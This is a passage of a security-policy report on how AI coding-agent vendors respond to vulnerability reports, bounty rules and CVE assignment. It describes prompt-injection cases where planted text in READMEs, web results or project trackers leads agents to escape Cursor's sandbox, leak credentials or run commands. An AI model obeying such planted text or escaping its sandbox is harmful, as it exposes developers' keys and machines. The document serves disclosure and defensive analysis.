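Vendors and researchers also disagree about how long the consent lasts. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes a developer who trusts a harmless project and works on it for months. Someone with access to the project then changes the agent's configuration to start a malicious program. When the developer downloads the latest changes and opens the agent, it runs the program without asking again.

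In February 2026, Mindgard reported that three products don't ask users to trust a workspace again after its contents change. Anthropic closed the report as Informative, OpenAI gave it its lowest priority, and Google marked it "Won't Fix – Intended Behavior". According to Mindgard, Anthropic said that trusting a workspace covers its future contents and that users should rely on code review to catch bad changes. OpenAI worried that asking users again after every change would cause approval fatigue.

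The vendors have a point about severity, because an attacker who can change a shared project can usually get code onto a developer's machine anyway by altering a test or build script. Anthropic's study of dangerous commands also found that approval fatigue is a problem.

But agent configuration seldom changes, so a prompt about it would add little to that fatigue. Mindgard proposes storing a fingerprint of the approved configuration and asking again only if the configuration changes. Codex already computes such a fingerprint. Cursor fixed a closely related flaw, CVE-2025-54136, within 13 days in 2025, and Visual Studio Code asks users to confirm trust again when an MCP server's configuration changes. These examples show that the protection is practical, though they don't show that other vendors must adopt it.

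### When the behaviour is intended

A vendor can also reply that the product worked as designed. Anthropic gave this answer to Phoenix Security, which examined Claude Code after Anthropic accidentally published the tool's source code on 31 March 2026. Phoenix Security's *Claude Code Critical vulnerability* reports three places where the program put outside text into a shell command.

The most serious report concerned credential helpers, which are user-specified commands that Claude Code runs in a shell to fetch an API key or cloud credential. An attacker who controls the settings file can specify a different command. The folder-trust dialog guards against this when a developer is present, but Claude Code skips the dialog in the non-interactive mode that pipelines use.

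Anthropic closed the report as Informative on 3 April, describing the behaviour as "working as designed". It said non-interactive mode "intentionally delegates trust decisions to the automation caller", and compared the feature with Git's credential helper, which also runs a command the user has chosen. Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability Three CVEs in Claude Code CLI* identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-35022 and reports that it could still be exploited in version 2.1.91.

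Anthropic is right that the setting exists to run a command. Phoenix supplied the malicious setting itself when it started Claude Code in its tests, so the results confirm what Anthropic had already said about the feature but don't demonstrate a theft through a stranger's pull request. Phoenix wants Claude Code to reject special shell characters in the setting, but that wouldn't stop an attacker from naming a script in the repository.

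The comparison with Git gives only weak support to either side. Phoenix Security counts seven CVEs since 2020 in Git's credential helper and related tools. In most of them, a helper the user had legitimately installed mishandled malformed data, such as a crafted web address or line break, whereas in Phoenix's scenario the attacker chooses the helper.

Phoenix's argument is much stronger for pipelines. The person who sets one up doesn't control what a stranger will later put in a pull request, so it is hard to argue that they have vetted the folder. Google gave the maximum severity score to nearly the same problem in Gemini CLI's headless mode, though Anthropic's argument about the automation caller would have excused it. The two companies disagreed about who should bear the risk, not about how the software behaved.

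Anthropic had a stronger case on CVE-2026-35020. Claude Code read the name of the user's terminal program from an environment variable and pasted it into a shell command. Anthropic replied that an attacker who can set such a variable must already be able to run code, so "no security boundary is crossed".

Phoenix Security lists ways to set a variable by editing a configuration file. With some of these files, the attacker wouldn't need the variable. For instance, anyone who can edit a pipeline's workflow file can add a command to it directly. A file of project variables is a better example because developers usually treat it as data, but the attack works only if something loads those variables into the environment where Claude Code starts.

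The code was worth fixing even if Anthropic was right to close the report, and vendors can fix an ordinary bug without calling it a vulnerability. According to Phoenix, Claude Code already used a safe method on Bun, one of the two JavaScript systems it supports, and used the unsafe one only on Node.js.

### Who should secure the Model Context Protocol?

The largest dispute over intended behaviour concerns MCP, which Anthropic created. In MCP's local mode, stdio, an application starts a server by running a command from its configuration. Anthropic's software kits do this for developers. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* argues that the kits are unsafe because they run whatever command they receive.

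The danger arises when an application lets outsiders influence that command. OX found this mistake in many products and lists ten CVEs. In several cases, an attacker could enter a command through a web page. In Windsurf, planted text could change the MCP configuration and run a command without the user doing anything. OX says it also ran commands on six live services. It estimates that 200,000 servers might be exposed, and flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* gives 7,374 as the number OX confirmed.

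OX repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the kits. Anthropic declined, but reports differ on its exact words. flyingpenguin quotes it as saying that the design "does represent a secure default", while The Register's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026) has "does not represent a secure default". The "not" is probably an error, because the first version fits Anthropic's refusal and OX's summary. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the only word Anthropic put on the record was "expected", and OX is the source for the rest of Anthropic's position.

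LangChain, which makes a popular toolkit for building agents, gave OX a similar answer and said application authors must check their inputs. Hirschberg (2026) supports this view in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, noting that when a developer opens a cloned repository in Visual Studio Code, six kinds of configuration file may get the chance to run commands. Hirschberg argues that if running a configured command is a vulnerability in itself, much of ordinary software development is vulnerable.

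This is a good defence of the protocol. A program that starts local tools has to run commands, and it can't check whether the application got a command from its owner or from a stranger. OX's preferred remedy, a list of permitted commands in the kits, would also do less than OX suggests. One of the ten CVEs is in Upsonic, which already had such a list, but attackers could get around it by passing harmful options to a permitted program, much as Meged did with Git.

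This defence is less convincing for the kits. When ten products make the same mistake with the same tools, a safer default would probably prevent more harm than ten separate patches. For example, Anthropic could make developers opt in before a command can come from user input. That wouldn't protect every application, but it would show developers that they are making a risky choice.

### Attacks that begin outside the threat model

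Cursor first rejected the DuneSlide report, then reversed its decision. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes two flaws that Cato AI Labs found in Cursor's sandbox. Cursor 2 ran terminal commands in the sandbox without asking the user, so the sandbox had to contain the agent by itself.

In the first flaw, CVE-2026-50548, the model could choose the folder in which a command ran, and the sandbox let the command write there even if the folder was outside the project. In the second, CVE-2026-50549, Cursor tried to find each link's real target, but if that failed, it treated the file as inside the project. An attacker could make it fail by, for instance, using a target that Cursor couldn't read.

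With either flaw, planted text could make the agent overwrite the program that enforces the sandbox, so later commands would run without restrictions. The text could come from a web search or a connected service, such as the project tracker Linear.

Cato reported both flaws on 19 February. Cursor rejected the reports four days later because its threat model didn't cover the misuse of MCP servers. Cato then went directly to Cursor's security team, which reopened them. Cursor fixed both flaws in version 3.0, released on 2 April. The flaws received a score of 9.8.

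The first reply was about where the hostile text came from, but both flaws were in the sandbox, which should restrict the agent regardless of what it has read. Even if the source mattered, Cursor's reason would fail, because a web search result can deliver the text without a connected service. Cursor also couldn't say that the user had approved the command, since it had designed the product not to ask for approval.

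Wiz identifies its GhostApproval finding in Cursor as CVE-2026-50549. Cato had reported its link flaw eight days before Wiz, and the title of the official record, MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), matches Cato's description better than Wiz's. Cursor seems to have treated the two reports as one problem.

None of the vendors in these disputes directly blamed the model, but Cursor's first reply to Cato came close by treating injected text as someone else's responsibility. That position is partly reasonable, since a report showing only that the model followed injected instructions once may not give engineers anything specific to fix. Cato's report also showed two ways to escape the sandbox, which engineers could fix.

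### Known weaknesses and failed reproductions

Cursor called Adversa's SymJack attack a duplicate because another researcher had already reported a problem with links. That is a fair reason not to credit the same discovery twice, but users can't tell from it whether they are safe. SymJack worked on a 20 May version of Cursor's command-line agent, about seven weeks after Cursor 3.0 had fixed the link flaw in the desktop editor.

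Closing a report as a known limitation is easier to defend if the vendor has told users about the limitation. Cursor described its list of permitted commands as "best-effort" and warned that bypasses were possible, so developers who read the warning know not to rely on the list alone. A disclosed limitation can still be fixed. According to danusminimus, in *The Agent Security Paradox When Trusted Commands In Cursor Become Attack Vectors*, Cursor called a bypass reported in August 2025 part of a "systemic issue" and released a fix in January 2026.

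A vendor that can't reproduce an attack has good reason to ask questions, especially when a model may behave differently from one run to the next, but only a weak reason to make a final decision. GitHub couldn't reproduce the Copilot leak either, until Guan supplied evidence from Copilot's own code. It is harder to understand why OpenAI called SymJack theoretical, because Adversa says it sent every vendor a working demonstration.

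### Does a later fix show that the first reply was wrong?

In an unusual case from July 2026, Cursor fixed a flaw before rejecting the report of it. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the flaw, which was in a feature that gives the command-line agent a separate copy of a project to work in. To prepare the copy, Cursor ran a set-up command from a file in the repository before asking whether the user trusted the project. The command ran outside the sandbox even if the user had turned the sandbox on.

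Manifold Security reported this on 20 July. Three days later, Cursor released a version that waits for the user to grant trust before running the command. Six days after the release, Cursor closed the report as Informative. According to Manifold, Cursor said that the attack required the user to clone or open a malicious repository, and that the report hadn't shown a way to bypass workspace trust.

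Neither reason is convincing. Cursor had accepted CVE-2025-64109, a 2025 flaw with the same precondition and a severity score of 8.8. The command ran before the trust prompt appeared, so the prompt didn't protect the user, even though the attack technically didn't bypass it. Cursor's fix put the command behind that prompt. This account comes from Manifold, and Cursor had not commented when Mascellino wrote.

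In this case the fix is strong evidence against the reply, because it restored a protection the product already offered. Similarly, in the DuneSlide case, Cursor told users that commands ran in a sandbox, and the fix made that true in two situations where it had been false.

Anthropic's response to SymJack is harder to judge. Adversa found that Claude Code 2.1.129 displayed warnings that 2.1.128 had lacked, and concluded that Anthropic had rejected the report "on paper" but fixed the flaw in practice. But Adversa's comparison shows only a partial fix. The new version warned clearly when a copy would change Claude Code's global settings. For a project's MCP configuration, it warned about the link but didn't name the real target. If the link led to the user's login keys, the only hint was in the wording of a secondary option to always allow access.

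These changes don't prove that Anthropic had come to agree with Adversa, because it may have planned them anyway, as it says it did with the earlier warning about links. Vendors often make improvements they never promised, and they would have a reason to make fewer if researchers treated each one as an admission. The better argument against Anthropic's reply is that the approval prompt didn't tell users what they were approving, which is the purpose of such a prompt.

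The lack of a fix doesn't prove that a behaviour is safe either. Augment still lets its agent write through a link without asking. Cursor's fix for the set-up command was incomplete, since Manifold says the command still runs outside the sandbox once the user trusts the project.

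## What do bug bounty programmes pay for in AI security, and what do they exclude?

Bug bounty rules settle many of these disputes before anyone files a report. Most programmes pay when a researcher shows that planted text let an attacker steal data, change something or run code. They generally don't pay just because a model followed the planted text. Each vendor's criteria are slightly different, so a flaw that earns thousands of dollars from one company may earn nothing from another. Several vendors also rewrote their rules during 2026, partly because AI tools had led to a very large number of reports.

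### What a model says and what an attacker gains

OpenAI gave the usual reason for excluding model safety issues when it opened its first bounty programme in 2023. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes it as saying that such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Engineers can move a key out of an agent's reach and check that the fix works, but a model retrained to withhold a forbidden answer may still give it when a user rewords the request.

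The argument works well for jailbreaks, but prompt injection is harder to classify because it usually involves both a model that followed the injected instructions and a harness that let it act. Most programmes therefore judge a report by what the attack caused. Google's AI programme, launched in October 2025, is an example, though accounts of it seem to conflict. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists prompt injection among the exclusions, along with jailbreaks. Yet *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Google pays for harmful actions by its AI systems and for leaks of users' data, including those caused by prompt injection. Both accounts can be right if Google pays for the harm and not for the injection alone.

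Mozilla's 0DIN, which buys reports of flaws in other companies' products, has the clearest version of the rule. Under its *Program Scope*, an application flaw must let the attacker read, write or execute something without permission. A flaw that affects only the model's output belongs in a separate category for models.

Under most of these rules, a researcher earns no bounty for showing that text planted in a README makes a coding agent recommend a particular library, because the only result is a strange answer. The finding can earn a bounty if the text makes the agent open a private file and post the contents.

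### The rules, with their dates

Anthropic published the security bounty policy in the table on 7 May 2026, and on the same day closed its earlier disclosure programme and sent researchers to the bounty (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI runs separate programmes for safety and security. It announced the safety programme on 25 March (OpenAI, 2026), and *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the security rewards as of 3 November. Google's scope and rewards date from October 2025, and its publication terms from December 2024. GitHub's current rewards apply to reports made from 27 July (GitHub, 2026).

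| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection alone | No, if it affects only the model's response | No | No | No |
| Injection that causes theft or an unauthorised action | Yes, if a flaw in Anthropic's code or systems allows it | Yes | Yes, unless Google lists it as a known issue | Only if it crosses a boundary that GitHub enforces |
| Jailbreaks | Separate programme, by application | Occasional private contests | Excluded; users can report them inside the product | No reward for unexpected model output |
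| Top reward | No maximum in the security policy; $35,000 for jailbreaks | Safety: $7,500. Security: $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | $10,000, or $30,000 and up for invited researchers |
| Proof required | Steps to reproduce the flaw and a working demonstration | Safety: an injection must work at least half the time | A clear harmful effect on security | A working demonstration of real impact |
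| Publication | After Anthropic confirms in writing | Non-disclosure agreement for a biology jailbreak contest | After reasonable notice and time for a fix | No new terms in the 2026 changes |

Three notes in Anthropic's policy also affect many reports about coding agents. In the mode that accepts edits automatically, Claude Code can change any file in the current folder, and other software may then run those files. Anthropic holds the user responsible for that, which rules out many attacks like those in IDEsaster when the user has chosen this mode. Anthropic was also reworking the dialog that asks permission to run commands, and warned that it would probably close reports of bypasses as duplicates. It treats flaws in its GitHub Actions as "non-core" unless they affect something more important.

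GitHub is the strictest of the four about injection. It lists prompt injection as ineligible for Copilot, including hidden text in issues and pull requests. A report about the agent that works on a repository should show the agent reaching something outside that repository or getting changes in without the required review. More generally, GitHub's *Ineligible submissions* covers features that work as intended and low risks that GitHub accepts for usability.

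### Google's list of known issues in Antigravity

Google released its Antigravity editor in November 2025, and researchers began reporting flaws almost at once. Willison noted that month that Google's page for bounty hunters listed data theft and code execution through the product's browser agent as known issues. Google was working on fixes but would not pay for new reports of either.

A list of known issues is fair because it saves researchers from spending a week on something the vendor already knows, and the vendor from paying twice for the same discovery. Google's timing was less fair. According to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Google started documenting the problems publicly only after reports began to arrive. Johann Rehberger, the researcher who wrote it, had also reported flaws to Windsurf in May 2025. Google later licensed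 Windsurf's code and built Antigravity on it, and Antigravity still had those flaws.

A known-issue list doesn't exclude every injection attack on a product. CyberScoop reports that Google paid Pillar Security for an attack that began with injection and got around Antigravity's Secure Mode, which is meant to restrict what the agent can do. Google therefore had a specific control to repair. Pillar reported the attack on 6 January 2026, and Google patched the flaw on 28 February.

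### One report in three programmes

Suppose a researcher repeats the favourite-colour attack with a test credential in the project's notes file. The developer has allowed the agent to post comments without asking, and text planted in the README makes it post the credential as a public comment. The attack works in 12 of 20 attempts.

If the agent is Codex, the report fits *OpenAI's safety programme*, which SecurityWeek confirms covers Codex. A third party's text took over the agent and made it leak sensitive information, and the attack's 60% success rate is above the required 50%. OpenAI would probably accept the report, or pass it to the security programme if it also showed a broken restriction, such as an escape from the sandbox. That transfer could matter a great deal to the researcher, since a critical security flaw in Codex can earn $30,000 before any bonus.

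*Anthropic's programme* would be less likely to pay if the agent were Claude Code. The harness let the agent read a project file and post a comment, as the developer had configured it to do. Anthropic could reasonably treat the rest as a problem with the model's response, which its policy excludes. The report would be stronger if Claude Code had skipped a required approval prompt, although in May such a report might have been a duplicate. Anthropic does accept reports of attacks that start with injection when one of its own controls fails, as it did for the leak through Hugging Face's download counters.

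Under GitHub's programme, the answer depends on which Copilot product the developer used. Microsoft owns Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, so GitHub would refer the researcher to Microsoft. If Copilot's agent had been working on GitHub's servers, GitHub would probably exclude the report, because the README and the notes were inside the assigned repository. The researcher would have a better case if the agent had taken a credential from the runner instead, because it would have reached outside the repository.

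The developer loses the same credential each time. The researcher could improve the odds of being paid by finding out which control failed, but sometimes the vendor never built one. Users may be more exposed in those cases, even though the researcher is less likely to be paid for reporting them.

### Does an attack have to work half the time?

OpenAI's 50% rule gives triage staff a clear test, which helps because engineers can't easily check a fix for an attack they can't reproduce. The essay on safety bounties calls the rule far too strict, because a serious attack can do a lot of damage even if it rarely works.

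The essay's argument is more convincing for attacks that take almost no money or effort to repeat. An attack that works 20% of the time would fail OpenAI's test, but an attacker who tried it on ten projects would have about an 89% chance of at least one success, assuming the results were independent.

The rule is also imprecise, because OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number of trials. An attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% has about a 38% chance of succeeding in fewer than five of ten trials. A researcher with a borderline attack would benefit from running it 50 or 100 times before filing.

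OpenAI may be more flexible in practice, since the essay quotes programme rules that also allow attacks with a "partial or probabilistic" effect if the harm is serious and the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke. A sliding scale might work better than a single threshold, so that theft of credentials could qualify at a lower success rate than a misplaced comment.

### Why a critical flaw can earn $100

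A bounty depends on severity, whether the flaw is new, how much the vendor cares about the product, and how useful the report is. It can therefore be much smaller than expected from the CVSS score alone.

Google's rewards vary with the importance of the product. SecurityWeek reports a maximum of $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product and $15,000 for the same attack in a standard one. Reporting an attack that steals sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either tier and up to $10,000 in the lowest. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google puts its coding agent Jules below the flagship tier and that bonuses for outstanding work can raise the top payment to $30,000.

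OpenAI multiplies the base reward for high-quality reports and adds loyalty bonuses in five tiers. According to Pogorelec, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average in November. OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting a reward and topped up rewards it had paid in the previous 30 days.

GitHub now pays fixed amounts, and the researcher's record matters as much as the flaw:

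| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher needs one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings to get an invitation. GitHub wants to reward people who study its products closely, but under this system one researcher can be paid about four times as much as another for an equally dangerous flaw.

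Anthropic's policy may partly explain why it paid Guan $100 for a flaw scored at 9.4. Under the policy, Anthropic can choose to pay $100 for reports that lead it to describe a security risk in its documentation, and it classes flaws in its GitHub Actions as non-core. Guan's report concerned one of these actions and led to a new warning. However, the policy dates from six months after the payment, and Anthropic had changed the code as well as adding the warning.

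GitHub's $500 payment for the Copilot leak falls between its current rates for low and medium flaws. A similar report might now earn no money. In a spring 2026 post, GitHub said it would send branded merchandise, not cash, to people whose reports lead to a fix but don't show a significant security impact. GitHub had described the Copilot leak in almost those words in its first reply to Guan.

The smaller payments may follow each company's rules, but they give researchers little reason to spend weeks on build pipelines. This may do the most harm with shared actions, where one overlooked flaw can expose thousands of projects.

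### Separate contests for jailbreaks

Vendors that exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary bounties sometimes pay large sums for them in separate programmes. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that gets forbidden answers to a wide range of questions. Anthropic gives accepted participants a set of harmful questions about biology and pays according to how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

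The contest avoids the difficulty OpenAI described in 2023. Anthropic doesn't have to decide whether every rude or dangerous answer is a bug, because it chose the questions and the grading scheme in advance. It is also testing a particular defence, its Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate models that screen users' prompts and the main model's answers. The top reward has risen from $15,000 in August 2024, according to the essay on safety bounties, to $25,000 in a later round that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

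OpenAI has run similar private contests. One offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5, running in the Codex desktop program, to answer all five of the contest's biology questions. It ran for about three months and was open only to applicants with relevant experience.

That contest used Codex, which could confuse someone looking for where to report an injection flaw. It tested whether a user could get dangerous information out of the model. It did not cover attacks in which a stranger's README takes over the user's agent.

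### Selling a flaw to somebody else

If a vendor rejects a finding, the researcher may be able to sell it to an independent buyer. One such buyer, 0DIN, pays for flaws in Cursor, Windsurf, Google's Antigravity, Amazon's coding agent Kiro and Microsoft's Copilot, among other products. It offers $1,000 to $5,000 for an attack that reads data without permission, $2,500 to $7,500 for one that changes data, and $5,000 to $15,000 for one that runs commands or code.

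Files and API keys count as data in the first category. At these rates, stealing a key from a covered product would earn at least ten times what Anthropic paid Guan, although 0DIN's list doesn't include Claude Code.

0DIN has exclusions too. It marks prompt injection as not applicable for Gemini in Google Workspace, but not for Antigravity. A sale to 0DIN doesn't oblige the product's maker to fix anything, so it does less for users than a report the vendor accepts. Still, 0DIN's price list is useful evidence in the argument over scope, because it shows that a buyer can define an injection flaw by what the attacker achieves, without first deciding whether the model, the harness or the user was at fault.

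### When may the researcher publish?

Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. The policy sets no deadline for giving that permission, though it refers researchers to HackerOne's general guidelines. A researcher whose report Anthropic has closed as Informative might reasonably wonder why they should wait, since Anthropic doesn't consider the flaw a vulnerability.

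Google's terms leave researchers more say over what they publish. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (December 2024) describes the policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". To be paid, researchers must give Google reasonable notice and time to fix the problem, but Google doesn't try to control what they publish afterwards. It often comments on their drafts.

The jailbreak contests are far more secretive. Participants in Anthropic's contest sign a non-disclosure agreement and need the company's consent to describe any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Secrecy makes some sense when a jailbreak could help somebody build a biological weapon. It would be much harder to justify for a flaw in a coding agent, because developers may need the details to protect their own projects.

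### The flood of reports in 2026

AI made it easy to search for flaws and even easier to write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, submissions to Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's safety programme, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, and most were false positives or poor AI-generated findings. Some came from beginners, but Ross McKerchar, head of security at Sophos, said experienced researchers were also "sometimes getting led on by the agents".

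Several programmes closed, at least temporarily. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, suspended their paid scheme in January, and the software company Nextcloud paused its own in April. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through the programme for its open-source software from 1 October. Google said that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid, and promised an update in early 2027.

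The pause may matter for coding agents, because Google publishes Gemini CLI as open source. Researchers can still try reporting flaws through Google's other programmes. The pause covers only flaws in the products themselves, not the repository settings and supply-chain components that are also in the programme's scope.

Some of the extra reports were real. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* reports that Microsoft paid 562 researchers a record total of at least $20 million in its latest bounty year, up from about $17 million paid to 344 researchers the year before. Microsoft credited the growing use of AI for the increase, but it had also widened the programme's scope partway through the year. The number of researchers paid rose by 63% and the total by about 18%, so the average per researcher fell from roughly $49,000 to $36,000.

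To curb bad AI-generated reports, Apple limited how many reports each researcher could have open and added a 30-day waiting period. Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*, notes the worry that this would delay credible reports, as soon happened to the security firm Bynario. The firm had filed 50 bugs in three weeks when it used AI to find a serious macOS flaw that let a remote attacker run commands with full control of the machine. The cap kept Bynario from reporting it quickly, but Apple eventually contacted the firm and fixed the flaw.

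*Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) described Google's changes to its rewards on 3 May, three months before Apple's cap made the news, although The Next Web places them in the same week as the news about Microsoft and Apple. SecurityWeek reports that the top Android reward rose from $1 million to $1.5 million, while standard Chrome rewards fell significantly. Google wanted to pay more for difficult attacks that AI couldn't yet produce and less for those AI had made routine. It also asked for short, concrete proof, since anyone could now generate a long write-up. According to TechRadar, Google paid 747 researchers $17.1 million in 2025 and expected to pay more in total in 2026, despite the smaller individual rewards.

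### What the flood does to triage

A false report can take longer to disprove than to write. Prompt injection reports are especially hard to disprove, because the reviewer may have to run the attack many times, on the right model version and with the same settings, before concluding that it doesn't work. A plausible transcript is weak evidence, since a language model can invent one.

Vendors have responded by asking for more proof when researchers submit a report. Anthropic closes theoretical reports written by AI as "Not Applicable" and requires a working demonstration. GitHub also requires one, but says it welcomes AI tools if the researcher checks their output. Distinguishing checked from unchecked AI output is sensible, because a ban on AI would reject useful reports. The chief executive of HackerOne told the Financial Times that good AI-assisted reports were becoming more common.

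Vendors also use reputation as a filter. GitHub lets researchers who fall short of a quality threshold make up to four initial submissions through HackerOne. That should be enough for an honest newcomer who has found one real flaw. But reports that GitHub closes as ineligible can lower a researcher's standing, and its rules on injection leave a lot open to interpretation. Someone who finds an unusual attack on Copilot may decide that reporting it isn't worth the risk.

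HackerOne now sells AI tools that check incoming reports. OpenAI has gone further than most, and its engineers use its models to find and reproduce flaws and to test fixes. Receiving too many reports is less of a problem for a vendor that can check each one with little effort. That may be one reason OpenAI could raise its rewards in November, a month after Google closed part of a programme.

### How wide should the scope be?

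GitHub makes the most detailed case for a narrow scope. It hosts more than 600 million repositories and can't vouch for all of them, so it expects users to decide which to trust. If a user clones a malicious project or asks an AI tool to analyse hostile code, GitHub regards that decision as the security boundary. It calls this shared responsibility and applies the same reasoning to "prompt injection via content the user chose to feed to an AI tool".

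This is partly persuasive. GitHub can't prevent every bad outcome that follows from opening a stranger's code. Paying for each new wording that fools a model would also use up money and staff time without making the product much safer, since a vendor that already knows its model can be fooled learns little from another example.

The word "chose" is the weak point, because the maintainer in the Copilot attack couldn't see the hidden instructions, and in many build pipelines the agent starts without anyone choosing anything. GitHub does invite reports of attacks that get past a real control without requiring the user to trust malicious content. It could make this much clearer by stating whether attacks that use hidden text or automatic triggers qualify.

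The essay on safety bounties argues for a far wider scope, with every lab paying for prompt injections, harmful actions by agents and dangerous information, and requiring much less proof that an attack works consistently. It also notes that OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six reports, and that recent payments averaged $250, the minimum. So few rewards could mean that the programme was stingy, that few people had tried, or that the products were fairly robust, which the essay considers the most likely explanation.

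Some of its proposals would be hard to run in 2026. Rewarding attacks that worked only once, or eventually hallucinations, would attract the kind of report that has overwhelmed triage teams. Its suggestion that vendors publish real examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons, is much more practical. Researchers could then see what qualifies before spending time on an attack, and vendors would receive fewer ineligible reports.

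For coding agents, the best rule is probably close to 0DIN's. A vendor would pay when planted text leads to theft, an unauthorised change or code execution, even if it couldn't guarantee that it could prevent similar attacks. It could still refuse duplicates and require a working demonstration. This would cost more than the present rules, and some payments would be for weaknesses the vendor can reduce but not eliminate. But a stolen publishing token can do the same harm whether or not the vendor thinks a security boundary was crossed.

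## Why do many paid or fixed flaws get no CVE or advisory?

A researcher who receives a bounty knows that the vendor took the flaw seriously, but everyone else who runs the software depends on a CVE or an advisory to learn about it. The best-documented reason vendors publish neither is that they consider the flaw a limit of the design. OpenAI's policy also excludes most flaws in hosted services. Overworked staff and restrictive bounty terms are also plausible reasons, but there is little evidence that either explains any particular case.

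### Who assigns a CVE, and for what?

The CVE Program, which the American non-profit MITRE administers, authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign CVEs for a stated range of products. There were more than 530 CNAs in August, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the first chance to assign a CVE to the CNA whose scope fits best, which is usually the vendor.

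The rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. They also count conditions that let someone violate a security policy, even one the vendor has only implied. Stealing a token through planted text seems to meet this definition, but a silly answer from a model does not. The table shows how some of the more detailed rules might apply to coding agents.

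| Situation | What the rules tell a CNA | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A default setting has surprising effects on security | Treat it as a vulnerability, though well-documented and widely known defaults may be exempt | Gemini CLI trusting folders automatically in headless mode |
| An attack gets past an inherently imperfect filter | Don't treat it as a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or this version of it has a specific flaw | New wording that fools an injection detector |
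| No fix exists | Assign a CVE anyway | A leak that the vendor can only make harder |
| The product is a cloud service or uses AI | Don't decide on that basis alone | GitHub's Copilot agent |
| A fix leaves part of the problem | Assign a new CVE or use the old one | Anthropic's successive patches to Claude Code |
| Several products use the same specification unsafely | Give each its own CVE if a safe way exists, or one CVE for all if it doesn't | The ten CVEs that OX Security lists for products using MCP |

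Many of these rules use the word "should", so a CNA can depart from them. Under the rules, a CNA that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign the CVE.

### What a researcher can do when the vendor declines

A researcher has the most leverage after publishing. If the vendor then refuses to assign a CVE or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. If the Root finds a vulnerability, it must have another CNA assign a CVE within 72 hours of learning about the refusal.

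If a vendor denies that a vulnerability exists, the researcher has to go through the programme's dispute process before publication. If the vendor acknowledges the vulnerability but doesn't want to assign a CVE, the researcher can ask a CNA of last resort. VulDB's *CVE Numbering Authority* describes one outside CNA that handles such requests by first asking the vendor's CNA, then proceeding on its own if the vendor rejects or disputes the report.

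An outsider could therefore have requested the missing CVEs for Comment and Control after Guan published the attack in April 2026, although the vendors were best placed to write accurate records.

An outside CNA can also withdraw a CVE it has published. VulnCheck, a security company, published CVE-2026-35022 on 6 April, three days after Anthropic had closed Phoenix Security's report about Claude Code's credential helpers. *CVE-2026-35022 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, NVD, shows the record at a later stage, scored 9.3 and labelled "Disputed". VulnCheck withdrew the identifier on 29 May. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-35022* (2026), it did so because Claude Code's help text contains a warning to run non-interactive mode only in trusted directories, which made the behaviour intended and documented.

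VulnCheck withdrew a related identifier the same day. Tenable's *CVE-2026-35020* (2026) gives much the same reason Anthropic had given about environment variables. This withdrawal is easier to defend than the first, because a warning in a tool's help text is weak evidence that people who run pipelines know about the risk, and Google assigned a CVE to nearly the same behaviour in Gemini CLI. Under the rules, other CNAs are to agree when a vendor says a vulnerability exists, but there is no matching instruction for when a vendor says it doesn't. Anthropic's view still prevailed in this case.

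### AI vendors that assign their own CVEs

OpenAI, Google and GitHub can all assign CVEs for their own products. Anthropic apparently gained the same authority on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026), an article from an AI-written news outlet. CISA had wanted AI companies to play a larger role in the CVE program since at least April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*.

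Anthropic can now issue CVE identifiers without involving another organisation, which may lead to more of them. But it also has the right of first refusal over flaws in Claude Code, so a company like VulnCheck would have to ask Anthropic before assigning one.

In August, Government Executive (2026) reported on a pilot for "AI researcher" CNAs, in which selected AI companies will assign CVEs to flaws that their models find in other organisations' software. The pilot does not create an authority to handle flaws in AI products. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets an initial period of six months and requires reproducible evidence and human checking.

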